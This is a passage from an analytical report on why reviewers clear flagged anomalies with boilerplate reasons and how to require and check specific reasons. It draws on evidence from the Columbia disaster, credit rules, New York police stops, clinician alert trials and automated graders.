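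| Chance that a reader reopens a wrongly cleared flag | Open after five layers | Open after the head of safety also checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59% | 59% |
| 10% | 66% | 70% |
| 30% | 77% | 84% |
| 50% | 84% | 92% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% |

The figure after five layers cannot exceed 90% in this table because the fifth layer makes its own mistakes, and only the head of safety can correct those.

These numbers assume that the layers make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful when they all read the same reason. At the other extreme, suppose that one real anomaly in ten looks so harmless that every reader would clear it, and that nobody would ever clear the other nine. Then 90% of real flags survive any number of layers, but sending the reasons upward rescues none of the rest, because every later reader agrees with the first. Real organisations are probably somewhere in between. (This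 is one argument for a blind second decision, in which the second reviewer never sees the first one's reason.)

### Sending the reason up with the flag

Nobody seems to have measured *r* in a working review system, and the Columbia case gives mixed evidence about it. When Ham read the original slides in January, she saw at once that the rationale was poor. A summary such as "foam loss reviewed, accepted risk" would have given her much less to criticise. But she had been present when Smelser presented those slides in October, and had let them pass. She noticed the weakness only once she had a pressing reason to look.

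The rule also works only if a flag stays visible when its status changes. The foam loss was left out of the next readiness review because it was classed as an "action" rather than an "anomaly". An organisation could require every flag to stay on the list under its original description, even if it is later reclassified. The Investigation Board recommended a stronger measure for NASA, in which an independent engineering authority with no responsibility for schedule or cost would decide what counts as an anomalous event.

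If reviewers clear 2,000 flags and write 25 words about each, the reasons come to 50,000 words, a hundred times the length of the one-page summary. An average reader would need about three and a half hours to read them all. A second-layer reviewer who sees a tenth of them may have time to read that share, but the head of safety would probably have to read only the reasons for flags whose possible consequences are worst.

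Investigating reopened flags can take much longer than reading the reasons. Suppose that 10 of 2,000 flags are real, and that the first layer wrongly clears one of these along with the 1,990 harmless ones. If the reasons are specific, the next reader might reopen a wrongly cleared flag half of the time and a harmless one 5% of the time. The organisation would then investigate about 200 harmless flags for each real one it recovers, which takes 50 hours at 15 minutes each. In the earlier example, the loss from a missed fault was equivalent to 200 hours, so the investigations would be worthwhile.

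If every reason is "isolated reading", the reader cannot tell the one bad clearing from the 1,990 good ones and can only reopen flags at random. Finding the bad one would then take about 500 hours of work, which would cost more than the fault.

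## Requiring specific reasons

When reviewers give "isolated reading" as the reason for clearing every flag, later readers can only choose which flags to reopen at random. The obvious remedy is a specificity requirement, a rule that each reason must name facts of the case. Whether this works depends on how the organisation words the rule, and perhaps even more on whether reviewers expect anyone to read their reasons.

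### Drafting the rule

A form that asks only for "a specific reason" leaves reviewers to guess what will count. It is better to ask for the item, the harmless explanation, the evidence that favours that explanation over the alarming one, and what would reopen the matter. For valve 4417, the entries might look like this:

| The reason must give | Entry that fails | Entry that passes |
|---|---|---|
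| The item | "Slow reading" | "Valve 4417, test of 10 March: 40 seconds against a limit of 5." |
| The harmless explanation | "Anomalous result" | "Timer T-88 was faulty and the valve closed normally." |
| The evidence for it | "Checked with workshop" | "T-88 failed its calibration check on 14 March. Retest on 15 March, at working pressure and with another timer: 4 seconds." |
| What would reopen the matter | "If circumstances change" | "Any closing time over 5 seconds in the next two tests." |

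The explanation has to be a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "the timer was faulty." "Anomalous result" doesn't qualify because it only restates the flag.

The evidence is the hardest part, because the reviewer has to keep the alarming explanation in mind. Here that explanation is a valve that sticks. A fact helps to clear the flag only if it would be less likely to turn up with a sticking valve than with a sound one. In the language of probability:

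odds of a real fault afterwards = odds before × (chance of this evidence if the fault is real ÷ chance of it if the fault is not)

Suppose again that one flag in 200 is real, so the odds of a real fault start at 1 to 199. One sticking valve among 10,001 would produce one slow log, so "isolated reading" is as likely with a real fault as without one, and the odds stay at 1 to 199. Suppose also that a sound valve passes a retest 99 times in 100, while a valve that sticks only sometimes passes one time in five. A passed retest then lowers the odds to about 1 to 985. If the timer also proves faulty, which happens in half of all false alarms but only one real case in 50, and the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds fall to about 1 to 25,000. These figures are invented, and reviewers don't need to do the calculation, but they can ask whether the same evidence would have turned up if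 the valve really were sticking.

The reopening condition matters most when the reason for clearing an anomaly is a promise. "Will retest on Friday" is boilerplate if nobody follows it up, as happened with most of the monitoring that American prescribers promised. With "Reopens on Saturday unless a retest is logged", the anomaly reopens by default, and the software can do this without anyone having to remember.

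A reviewer who cannot fill in the evidence should also be able to escalate the flag without a penalty. Otherwise, the easiest way to finish the form is to make something up. The full form takes time to read (the passing entries above come to about 50 words), so stock phrases may still be better for types of flags that reviewers rarely clear wrongly.

### The swap test

A quick test for boilerplate is whether the reason would be equally true of another flag of the same type. Brandes applied much the same standard to the platform statements.

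Suppose the next flagged log is for valve 2093, which has a cracked seal. "Isolated reading" and "Reviewed and cleared" would be just as true of that log, so both fail. The sentence about timer T-88 passes because it would be false of valve 2093, whose technician used a different timer.

Reviewers can pass a careless version of the test by copying details from the flag. "The reading of 40 seconds for valve 4417 is isolated and not representative" applies to no other valve, but it gives no more reason to clear the anomaly than the same sentence without the numbers. The checker should therefore strike out everything the reviewer could have copied from the flag and test what is left.

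The test can also be too strict. If T-88 timed 30 valves before the workshop found the fault, the same explanation is valid for all 30 flags, so the checker should choose a second flag that does not share the stated cause. It would also make sense to let the reviewer clear the 30 together, with one explanation and a separate retest result for each valve.

A reason can pass the test and still be irrelevant or false. "The workshop repainted this valve in February" might be true of no other flagged valve, but paint has nothing to do with closing times. The prescribers who dismissed drug-interaction warnings with "Barrett's esophagus" also gave irrelevant reasons, which the question about evidence is meant to catch.

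Specificity is a matter of degree, so it can be more useful to ask how many other flags the reason would fit. Among 2,000 flags, "isolated reading" might fit nearly all of them, "faulty timer" perhaps 100, and "T-88 failed its calibration check on 14 March" about 30. With the retest result added, the reason fits one. (Programs can run rough versions of this test on a whole file of reasons.)

### A credit rule that bans circular reasons

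Regulation B, the US rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, is one of the few legal texts that name the empty reasons they forbid. A lender that refuses credit must notify the applicant and either state its reasons or offer to provide them. The wording is a useful model for a flag rule, although the lender is explaining a decision against someone rather than the dismissal of a warning, and the applicant has a strong motive to read the explanation.

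Section 1002.9(b)(2), quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, requires a lender to give specific reasons for refusing credit and to indicate the principal ones. The lender may not say merely that it relied on its "internal standards or policies", or that the applicant did not reach a qualifying credit score. Both statements are circular, because being refused already means failing to meet the lender's standards. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the 1976 legislative history, which gives examples of what applicants should learn instead, such as that they had moved to the area or changed jobs too recently.

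A flag rule could copy this technique by treating a reason as insufficient if it states only that the reviewer examined the item, that the item met the criteria for clearing, or that a program gave it a low risk score. Reviewers would then know which phrases to avoid, and a checker who rejected a reason could cite the rule instead of arguing about style.

In other respects, Regulation B requires less than a flag rule should. According to the official commentary, a lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The sample form in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Appendix C to Part 1002* lists stock reasons to tick, including "temporary or irregular employment". That phrase fits many refused applicants. It works tolerably well because the applicant already knows the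 facts, and someone who has held the same job for ten years can see at once that the lender has made a mistake. The head of safety can't check a stock reason this way, because all they know about valve 4417 is what the record contains.

The commentary also addresses a problem that hospital menus create, where the actual reason is not on the list. A lender that ticks the nearest entry on the form instead does not satisfy the rule, because the stated reason must be accurate as well as specific. The text on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations, gives the example of a lender that considers only references from banks and similar institutions. Such a lender must tell the applicant "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". The sample forms were still in the regulation when CustomsMobile last checked for updates, on 24 August 2026.

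### New York's order of 5 March 2013

A legal text can show how to word a requirement, but not whether it changes what people do. The best evidence on that comes from a change to the paperwork for police stops in New York.

Before 2013, officers recorded each stop mainly by ticking boxes on the UF-250 form. They also had to write the details in their notebooks, but they did not have to hand those notes in. On 4 March 2013, plaintiffs suing the city over its stops asked a federal court to require a narrative section on the form. The next day, the chief of patrol, James Hall, ordered officers to photocopy their notebook narratives of why they had stopped each suspect and give the copies to supervisors after every shift.

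Hall testified that the timing was a coincidence, while the plaintiffs' lead lawyer called it gamesmanship. Either way, officers probably didn't expect the order, which makes its effect easier to measure. *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform* (Mummolo, 2018) estimates that effect from the department's records of nearly 3.2 million stops from 2008 to 2015.

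Mummolo focused on the roughly 830,000 stops in which the officer suspected someone of illegally carrying a weapon. These stops have a fairly objective outcome, because the officer either found a weapon or did not. Most of the weapons were knives. Before the order, officers found a weapon in about 3.5% of these stops, and this "hit rate" had been stable for years.

The method, an interrupted time series, looks for a sudden jump on the day of the order. In simplified form, the model for each stop is

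*weapon* = *α* + *τ* × *memo* + *s*(*d*) + *ε*

Here *weapon* is 1 if the officer found a weapon and 0 otherwise, *memo* is 1 for stops on or after 5 March, *α* is the starting level, and *ε* covers everything else. The coefficient *τ* is the size of the jump, which estimates the effect of the order. The term *s*(*d*) allows for gradual trends in crime or policing before and after the order, so only something else that changed abruptly on about the same day could be mistaken for its effect.

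Mummolo estimated the jump in eight ways, and the results ranged from 1.0 to 5.1 percentage points, all statistically significant. The largest estimate compares the averages before and after the order, so it includes the effects of anything else that happened up to the end of 2015. The six estimates that allow for trends give a safer range of 1.0 to 3.0 points. This range implies that officers went from making about 29 stops for each weapon they found to between 15 and 22. When Mummolo used only stops close to the date of the order, the estimates were less precise and some were no longer significant, but none was negative.

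The hit rate rose because officers made fewer weapon stops, while the number of stops that produced a weapon did not change detectably. In the 100 days on either side of the order, the estimated drop was about 30 to 120 weapon stops a day, depending on the model, though the smaller estimates could be due to chance. Officers seem to have given up mostly stops that would have found nothing.

Making fewer stops would not have been enough to raise the hit rate. The number of weapon stops had also fallen sharply in 2012, perhaps because supervisors relaxed their demands, but the hit rate had hardly moved. After the order, officers became more selective.

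Mummolo interviewed six officers by telephone in early 2015. One remembered thinking, "They're really watching us now." Another said that supervisors used to look at the notebooks only after an allegation or when a case went to court, but now looked without any allegation and were "trying to find a reason to penalize us". A third said that officers were staying out of situations they would have got involved in a few years earlier. The six did not all agree, and six officers who were willing to talk cannot represent a force of more than 30,000, but their accounts are consistent with the data.

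The evidence also comes from one city, and only the immediate jump in the hit rate can be credited to the order with much confidence. The rate stayed high until the end of 2015, but by then the city had lost the lawsuit and had a new mayor and police commissioner. Officers found far fewer weapons in later years, which might have been a delayed harm from the order, but homicides did not jump when it took effect. The order did not remove the racial gap in hit rates, and there are some signs that it worked better in neighbourhoods with more white residents.

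For the flag rule, the most important limit is that Mummolo measured what officers did, not what they wrote, so their narratives may have been detailed or boilerplate. The two cases also work in opposite directions, because an officer can avoid explaining an action by not acting, while a reviewer can avoid explaining a clearing by passing the flag upward. If a new rule led reviewers to pass upward a third of 2,000 flags that they would otherwise have cleared, the next layer would receive 667 more flags, or about 167 hours of work at 15 minutes each. Some of that work would be worthwhile, but an organisation should plan for it beforehand.

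### Trials with doctors

Randomised trials have tested a similar requirement on doctors overriding warnings, a task closer to clearing a flag. In the first trial, doctors saw an alert if they prescribed an antibiotic for a respiratory infection. The alert contained a summary of the treatment guideline, a request for a free-text justification, and a notice that other clinicians would be able to see the answer in the patient's record. If the doctor left the box blank, the software entered "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given" in the record. A doctor who cancelled the prescription didn't have to write anything.

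Persell, Doctor and colleagues (2016), in *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, tested an alert requiring justification for antibiotic prescriptions in a study of 28 clinicians at one Chicago practice and found no effect. For illnesses that antibiotics do not help, clinicians who had to justify their prescriptions reduced their prescribing from 22.2% of visits to 4.7%, and the others also reduced theirs, from 29.4% to 5.9%. After adjusting for earlier prescribing, the odds of a prescription were almost the same with the alert as without it (odds ratio 0.98).

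That result is too imprecise to show that the alert was useless. The clinicians wrote only 46 of these unneeded prescriptions in the year, and the alert may have more than halved the odds of one or more than doubled them. Since prescribing fell to about one visit in 20 in both groups, the alert also had little room to reduce it further.

The same researchers then ran a larger, 18-month trial with 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, randomising whole practices instead of individual doctors. Unneeded prescribing fell from 23.2% of visits to 5.2% in the practices with the justification alert. It also fell, from 24.1% to 13.1%, in the control practices, where clinicians received only education about the guidelines and didn't have to justify prescriptions. The alert was clearly useful, accounting for a reduction of 7.0 percentage points after adjustments (95% confidence interval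 2.9 to 9.1).

A more recent trial extended the idea to unnecessary care for older patients at 60 clinics of Northwestern Medicine, a Chicago-area health system. Medical Xpress (2024) quotes the alert for prostate cancer screening, which warned doctors that no guideline recommended the test and that the procedures that follow it can do harm. It said that if they went ahead without a justification, "the unnecessary test will be noted on the health record". *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability* (2024) reports clear reductions in two kinds of testing and a small change in the third target, overtreatment of diabetes.

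| Trial | Unneeded care before the trial | Effect of the alert | A year after the alert stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics, 28 clinicians | 22.2% of visits | None detected | Not reported |
| Antibiotics, 248 clinicians | 23.2% of visits | 7.0 percentage points lower | Prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% |
| Prostate screening, about 370 clinicians | 24.9 tests per 100 patients a year | 8.7 fewer per 100 | The reduction did not last |
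| Urine tests, the same clinicians | 23.9 tests per 100 patients a year | 5.5 fewer per 100 | The reduction lasted |

The last column comes from follow-up studies. *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care* (Linder, Meeker and colleagues, 2017) followed up the larger antibiotic trial 12 months after it ended. According to a summary by USC Price School, prescribing over those months fell from about 14% to 12% in the control practices and rose in the justification group, so the gap between them shrank from about eight percentage points to two. For the Northwestern trial, HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025) describes a similar relapse in prostate screening but not in urine testing. Apart from the urine tests, doctors do not seem to have formed a habit that lasted without the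 alert, so an organisation should expect to keep a specificity requirement in place permanently.

The trials may also make required justifications look more effective than they would be under a flag rule, because a doctor who gave up on the justification and cancelled the order had done what the researchers wanted. The trials therefore show that the requirement discourages poorly supported overrides, but not that the doctors who went ahead wrote reasons anyone could check.

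### Writing and being read

A required reason might improve decisions because writing it makes the reviewer think, or because the reviewer is more careful when somebody else will see it. An organisation that needs only the first effect can file the reasons without reading them.

None of these studies separated the two effects, but most of the evidence favours the second. New York's officers were already supposed to write notes about every stop, and the order added that a supervisor would receive them. The order may also have increased the writing itself, which would weaken the comparison, because the plaintiffs argued that earlier audits had found many officers not writing the notes at all. But the officers Mummolo quotes talked about being watched, and none said that writing had clarified their thinking.

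In the Chicago pilot, too, clinicians who received no intervention cut their unneeded prescribing during the trial year, from 12.3% of visits to 3.4%. They wrote no justifications, but they knew that researchers were studying their prescriptions. Ten doctors at the same practice who did not take part reduced theirs only from 35.3% to 28.6%. Persell and colleagues suspect that being observed was the main cause. But unlike those ten doctors, the participants had also volunteered, completed a short course on the guidelines and received up to $300 a month.

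In the larger trial, some practices received monthly emails that compared each clinician's prescribing with that of the best performers. The emails reduced unnecessary prescribing by 5.2 percentage points, nearly as much as the justification alert, without requiring clinicians to write anything. Doctors apparently respond to what colleagues or managers may think of them, and requiring a visible justification is one of several ways to prompt that response.

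Doctors at the Riyadh hospitals almost never typed a readable reason, which is weak evidence for the same conclusion. Nothing in the study suggests that they expected anyone to read their reasons, but many of the alerts were also too trivial to deserve an explanation.

The earlier inequality gives a rough idea of how much reading is enough. With its starting figures, in minutes, investigating becomes cheaper for the reviewer once the chance of an objection is high enough:

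*a* > (15 − 6) ÷ 120 = 7.5%

That means readers would have to send back about one stock reason in 13, which they can do without reading everything. In the trials, it was enough for doctors to believe that colleagues might look. Nobody knows how long that belief would last if no colleague ever commented, but it seems to have lasted at least 18 months in the larger antibiotic trial.

An organisation with a large queue could measure the two effects itself by randomly assigning reviewers to give no reason, write a reason that goes into a file, or write one that a named colleague will read. It could then compare how often each group wrongly clears planted anomalies.

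### What the doctors wrote

People who expect their reasons to be read may make better decisions but still write reasons that aren't worth reading. *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* (Brown, Zelch and colleagues, 2022) collected the justifications from three small pilot studies in Chicago in 2019. The alerts worked like those in the antibiotic trials and covered opioids, risky drug combinations in older patients, and unnecessary tests.

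Doctors wrote a justification about 64% of the time, for a total of 560. The justifications averaged 28.7 characters, about the length of "risk and benefits discussed", one of the entries. The shortest had two characters and the longest 224.

Three physicians then rated whether each justification described an appropriate decision. They judged 29% appropriate, 6% inappropriate and 65% uncertain. These shares are approximate because the published counts of ratings add up to 579 instead of 560. The entries were hard to rate because they were short, and the physicians had to discuss 70% of them to agree on a category.

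An "uncertain" rating directly measures whether the justification was adequate. In about two cases out of three, three qualified raters who saw only the justification could not tell whether the decision was sound. The doctor may still have been right, and a colleague treating the patient could read the rest of the visit notes. The higher layers of a review are usually in the same position as the raters, because they receive the justification without the log.

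Many of the entries would fail the swap test. The most common generic phrase was "Benefits outweigh risk", and others included "discussed", "Pt insistence" and "have exhausted alternatives". "Covering for Dr. X" relies on another doctor's authority. A larger group of entries contained only a diagnosis, such as "kidney stone" or "anxiety", which describes the patient but doesn't explain why the doctor chose a risky drug over a safer one.

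The better entries were not much longer. One doctor prescribed an opioid and explained, "Cannot use nsaids b/c of renal disease. short course until evaluation". (NSAIDs are painkillers such as ibuprofen.) In 11 words, the doctor ruled out the obvious alternative, gave a reason a colleague could check against the patient's kidney tests, and said when the treatment would be reviewed. This meets most of the four-part rule and suggests that brevity was not the main problem. The alert prompted doctors to justify the order, but not to give evidence or say what would change their minds.

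Doctors gave better reasons for the type of alert they justified less often. They justified only 21% of the alerts about unnecessary tests, but the physician raters judged about 60% of those justifications appropriate. For opioids, they justified 76% of the alerts, and the raters approved 19% of the justifications for new prescriptions and 28% of those for renewals. Perhaps doctors who could easily cancel a test, or leave the box blank, wrote only when they had something to say. However, there were only 38 justifications for tests, and the need for a test may be easier to explain in a few words than the need for an opioid. Still, an organisation should not treat a high completion rate as a sign that the reasons are good.

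### Menus and free text

A requirement for specific reasons seems to call for free text, since no menu can list the facts of a future case, but free text is hard to count and search. *Coded entry versus free-text and alert overrides* (Seidling, Paterno and colleagues, 2010) compared the two in a natural experiment. Two hospital prescribing systems used the same database of drug interactions, but doctors chose a reason from a list in one and typed it in the other. The study covered only alerts that both systems issued and that doctors had to acknowledge, a total of 15,636 in a year.

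The reasons from the menu matched those from the free-text system only 46% of the time. Doctors who typed their reasons gave many that the menu did not offer. They often wrote that the alert itself was inappropriate and explained why, which is what the people who maintain the alerts most need to know. Doctors who saw the same warnings with a menu had to record such objections under a different reason or leave them out.

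Free text contained many spelling and typing errors, and doctors wrote "will monitor as recommended" in 209 different ways. So typing a reason does not prevent boilerplate, and it makes it harder to count.

Some of the mismatch may come from differences between the doctors or patients at the two sites, because doctors were not randomly assigned to a system. Even so, a difference this large is a reason not to treat menu choices as a record of what doctors thought.

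Adding more entries to the menu is a poor solution. One of the American sites that Wright and colleagues examined already offered 100 coded reasons. A long list gives a hurried reviewer more wrong answers to choose from, and even a perfect list can only classify the explanation.

Using both a menu and a text box is probably best. For the valves, a short menu could record the type of explanation, such as a faulty instrument, a copying error, or a repair the workshop has already made. Reviewers would then use a text box to give the evidence and say where to find it. The menu also needs an entry for "the flag is wrong", with a box to explain why, because without it, reviewers who disagree with a flag will choose a false explanation.

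### Avoiding the rule

People can also respond to a demanding form by not filling it in. In New York, the simplest way for officers to do this was to stop someone without recording it. Mummolo accepts that some stops surely go unreported. If officers had begun to hide more of the stops in which they found nothing, the hit rate would have risen even though they were treating the public no differently.

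Before the order, 35 of every 1,000 weapon stops found a weapon and 965 did not. To raise the hit rate from 3.5% to 4.5% by concealment alone, officers would have had to leave roughly 23% of the failed stops unrecorded, and to raise it to 6.5%, roughly 48%. That would be a lot of missing paperwork, but it is possible because supervisors rarely see the stops.

Mummolo therefore looked for signs that officers were hiding stops. Officers in the interviews agreed that those in plain clothes were more likely to leave a stop unreported. A person stopped by a uniformed officer can identify the officer in a complaint, and an investigation that found no form would probably go badly for the officer. If hiding explained the result, the jump should have been smaller among uniformed officers, who made about 70% of the stops, but it was nearly identical. Concealment is therefore unlikely to explain most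 of the effect, though it can't be ruled out because all the data come from stops that officers chose to record.

Officers could also have recorded stops under a different suspected crime, for example by reporting a weapon stop that found no weapon as a suspected burglary. If they had, recorded stops for other crimes should have increased, and a smaller share of those stops should have turned up weapons. Mummolo found neither change. In the Chicago pilot, Persell and colleagues checked whether doctors had started to record different diagnoses that would make an antibiotic look reasonable, and found no sign of it.

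It isn't always clear what counts as avoidance. Some of the alerts that Brown and colleagues studied would not have appeared if the doctor had already entered the relevant diagnosis, such as a past prostate cancer, and the researchers expect doctors to learn this. Entering a true diagnosis improves the record and prevents a needless alert. But the software also withholds the alert when the diagnosis is doubtful, which lets the doctor avoid the question.

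In a layered review, a flag that nobody raises is the equivalent of an unrecorded stop. A first-layer reviewer who notices the 40-second closing time can flag it and then write four entries to clear it, or can leave it out of the summary and write nothing. A stricter rule for clearing flags makes the second choice more tempting, and later readers will see no trace of it. Where possible, the people who must justify clearing a flag should therefore not also decide whether to raise it. A simple program can flag every closing time over five seconds, and technicians can flag their own odd readings. For anomalies that only a reviewer can recognise, the organisation can at least track how many flags reviewers raise. If they raised 20 per thousand logs before the rule and 12 afterwards, a change in their habits is a more likely explanation than an improvement in the valves.

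## Checking reasons automatically

A requirement that reasons be specific works only if somebody reads them, and an average reader would take about seven hours to read 2,000 reasons of 50 words each. A program needs minutes, so most organisations will want to automate at least part of the job. The available checks differ a good deal in what they can detect, and are listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

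| Check | What it takes in | What it returns | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled fields | One record | Pass or fail | Any text at all |
| Consistent fields | One record | A list of contradictions | An invented story that agrees with itself |
| Near-duplicate search | All of a reviewer's reasons | Groups of similar reasons | Rewording |
| Information measure | The reason, the flag and the decision | A number | An invented fact |
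| Language-model grader | The reason, usually with the case | A grade and a comment | A plausible reason with something missing |
| Citation check | The reason and the documents it cites | Match, mismatch or not found | A real document that proves nothing |

### Filled fields and consistent fields

Brandes tested the simplest kind of check, schema validation, in which a program compares a record's structure with a formal template. Brandes took three good invented records, made 164 copies with one defect each, and ran the check on them.

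| Defect | Copies | Caught by schema validation |
|---|---|---|
| A required section deleted | 51 | 51 |
| An answer left empty | 60 | 0 |
| A field deleted that only this type of decision needs | 23 | 0 |
| Two fields made to disagree | 30 | 0 |

The program caught all 51 deleted sections and none of the other 113 defects. Brandes warns against treating 51 out of 164 as a detection rate, because Brandes chose the mix of defects. With twice as many deleted sections, the program would have scored 47% instead of 31%. Three stricter checks caught the other 113 defects, but that result was also guaranteed because Brandes had designed the checks and the defects together.

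A second test is more informative because it doesn't depend on the mix. Brandes replaced every value in a record with the emptiest one the template allowed. The record still passed, although all 19 fields that should have explained the decision were empty, leaving no claim, rule or rationale. Rejecting empty fields easily fixes this fault, but a program that checks only for empty fields will accept "VIDE" or "CCCC".

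Comparing fields with each other catches more. Brandes's version tests nine relations, such as whether the record lists every item of evidence that its rule relies on, and whether any of the evidence dates from after the decision. For the valves, a program could catch a retest dated two days after the reviewer cleared the flag, or a reason that names timer T-88 when the technician's log names another timer. Another of the nine tests fails any record written more than 24 hours after the decision. That would expose a reason written only when an auditor asked for it, provided the software sets the date and the reviewer can't change it.

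A false record passes the general checks as long as its parts agree, as the one about the disputed data label did. An accurate record of a mistaken decision passes too. In another of Brandes's constructed examples, a rule treated a change to a clinical trial's main outcome as material only if it came after enrolment began. The record correctly listed a change made before the trial's start date, but the decision was still "material" because the system had never compared the two dates. The general checks missed the error, but a check written for that rule could have caught it by comparing the dates, so it is probably worth writing specific checks for rules that come up often. For example, if the pipeline operator accepts retests only at working pressure, a program can look for the pressure reading and reject a bench test.

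### Comparing a reviewer's reasons with each other

Some boilerplate can be detected only by comparing records. Each of the five template-made examples from Brandes passed every check on its own, but comparing them revealed the repeated text.

A near-duplicate search makes this comparison for a whole file. Two thousand reasons form about two million pairs, which is a small job for a computer. One common method is TF-IDF, which Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used to compare cover letters with job advertisements. It gives each word in a text the weight

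*weight* = *f* × log(*N* ÷ (1 + *n*))

where *f* is how often the word appears in that text, *N* is the number of texts, and *n* is the number of texts that contain the word. Rare words therefore count for more. The program treats each text's weights as a vector and takes the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 for two texts with the same words in the same proportions and 0 for texts with no words in common.

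This weighting can hide the boilerplate that the search is meant to find. Suppose a reviewer has written 100 reasons about valves, and 60 of them read "Valve 4417: isolated reading, not representative" with a different number each time. The repeated words get little weight because so many reasons contain them, while each valve number gets a lot because it appears only once. Two of these 60 reasons then have a similarity of only about 0.05 (leaving out "not", which such programs usually ignore). Counting all words equally raises the figure to 0.8, and deleting the valve numbers first raises it to 1. The program should therefore first remove everything the reviewer could have copied from the flag, as a person applying the swap test would.

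The search for repeated wording misses reasons that have been reworded. Rewording can happen by accident, as with the 209 versions of "will monitor as recommended", and a language model can produce 2,000 variants on request. The search also flags honest repetition, such as the same reason given for 30 valves that the workshop tested with the same faulty timer. Its output is therefore best used as a list of entries to investigate.

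### Measuring the information in a reason

Researchers who study explanations in ordinary language have tried to measure directly whether a reason adds anything. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, start from a baseline sentence that merely combines the question with the answer. For the question of where to keep mushrooms fresh, the baseline is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They train one language model to predict the answer from the baseline alone and another to predict it from the baseline plus a reason. The score is

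REV = log *p*(answer | reason and baseline) − log *p*(answer | baseline)

A positive score means the reason made the answer more likely, zero means it added nothing, and a negative score means it pointed to a different answer.

For valve 4417, the answer is "clear" and the baseline might be "The slow reading on valve 4417 needs no further attention." Suppose that the first model gives "clear" a probability of 40%. With natural logarithms, three possible reasons would score as follows:

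| Reason added to the baseline | Probability of "clear" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Isolated reading, not representative." | 40% | log(0.40 ÷ 0.40) = 0 |
| "Timer T-88 failed its calibration check. Retest: 4 seconds." | 90% | log(0.90 ÷ 0.40) = 0.81 |
| "The valve stuck again in the retest." | 10% | log(0.10 ÷ 0.40) = −1.39 |

Chen and colleagues tried the measure on 250 everyday questions. Explanations written by people scored 1.14 on average, while trivial sentences that the researchers took from a database because they contained the answer scored 0.26. For a question about how a dog communicates with another dog, the database supplied "Bark is covering", which scored −4.37. The measure also gave low scores to boilerplate. In a different dataset, most of the human explanations followed a template such as "A implies B", and they averaged only 0.08.

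These results are now mostly of historical interest, because later work found a serious fault. The baseline sentence contains the answer, so the first model may read the answer from it. If that model already gives "clear" a probability of 98%, even a perfect reason can score no more than log(1 ÷ 0.98), or 0.02. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports REV scores for yes-or-no questions such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. Completely circular reasons such as "The answer is True" scored 0.147, while the relevant facts about people and horses scored −0.038.

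Jiang and colleagues propose a replacement that begins with a small, crude model that predicts the answer from the reason alone. The words it relies on probably give the answer away. A second model rewrites these words to suit each possible answer, and the researchers train the final scoring model to ignore whatever changes between the versions. Under this measure, the relevant facts scored 0.115 and the circular sentences 0.038. Adding a circular sentence to the facts hardly changed their score. The measure also ranked explanations from four language models in the same order as human judges did. For cleared flags, an equivalent score would ignore "reviewed and cleared" and measure what remains.

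Neither measure would be easy to use in a review system. Nearly all flags end in "clear", so a model can predict the decision without any reason, and the score has almost no room to rise unless the organisation trains the model on a more even mix of decisions. The training also requires thousands of good reasons, which an organisation with a boilerplate problem doesn't have. REV also doesn't measure whether a reason is true, so an invented calibration failure would score as well as a real one. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the language model GPT-3 answered 77% of questions correctly and Google's LaMDA 59%, but their explanations scored about the same (0.92 and 0.99).

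A high score also may not mean that a person can use the reason. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a model to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation, then used two programs to extract the passages behind each prediction. One program scored 0.61 and 0.78 on automatic measures of whether the passages drove the model's prediction, while random passages scored 0.25 and 0.45. But a legal expert who read its extracts for ten cases found that in seven they neither supported the outcome nor gave enough information to reach it. The other program failed on both counts in nine cases out of ten. One expert and ten cases are a very small sample, but many of the extracts were scraps such as "stated that, based", which clearly explain nothing.

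### Language models as graders

A language model can read a reason much as a colleague would and comment on what is missing, but it is less certain that its comments will pick out the right things.

*RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on decisions that apply written rules to facts, such as whether a contract permits something. In its opening example, an insurer is right to reject a claim because the policy doesn't cover the loss. A justification based on a missed deadline reaches the same answer for a bad reason, because it overlooks a valid waiver. On average, 40% of the correct answers from six language models had incomplete justifications of this general kind.

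The researchers then had 17 automatic graders score the justifications. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a grader scores a randomly chosen complete justification above a randomly chosen incomplete one, so 50% is no better than chance. When every answer was correct, the best grader reached 57.7%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 53.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 70% when the set included wrong answers, so much of its apparent skill probably came from noticing that an answer was wrong. Another grader, Llama-3.1-70B, passed 98% of the complete justifications but caught only 11% of the incomplete ones. These results are discouraging for the flag rule, because most decisions to clear a flag are correct and the grader has to find the bad reasons among them.

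A small model trained on examples of complete and incomplete justifications did somewhat better, reaching 69%, but at its usual threshold it still caught only a third of the incomplete ones. All these figures may be slightly too low, because the automatically generated answer key agreed with human reviewers 84% of the time.

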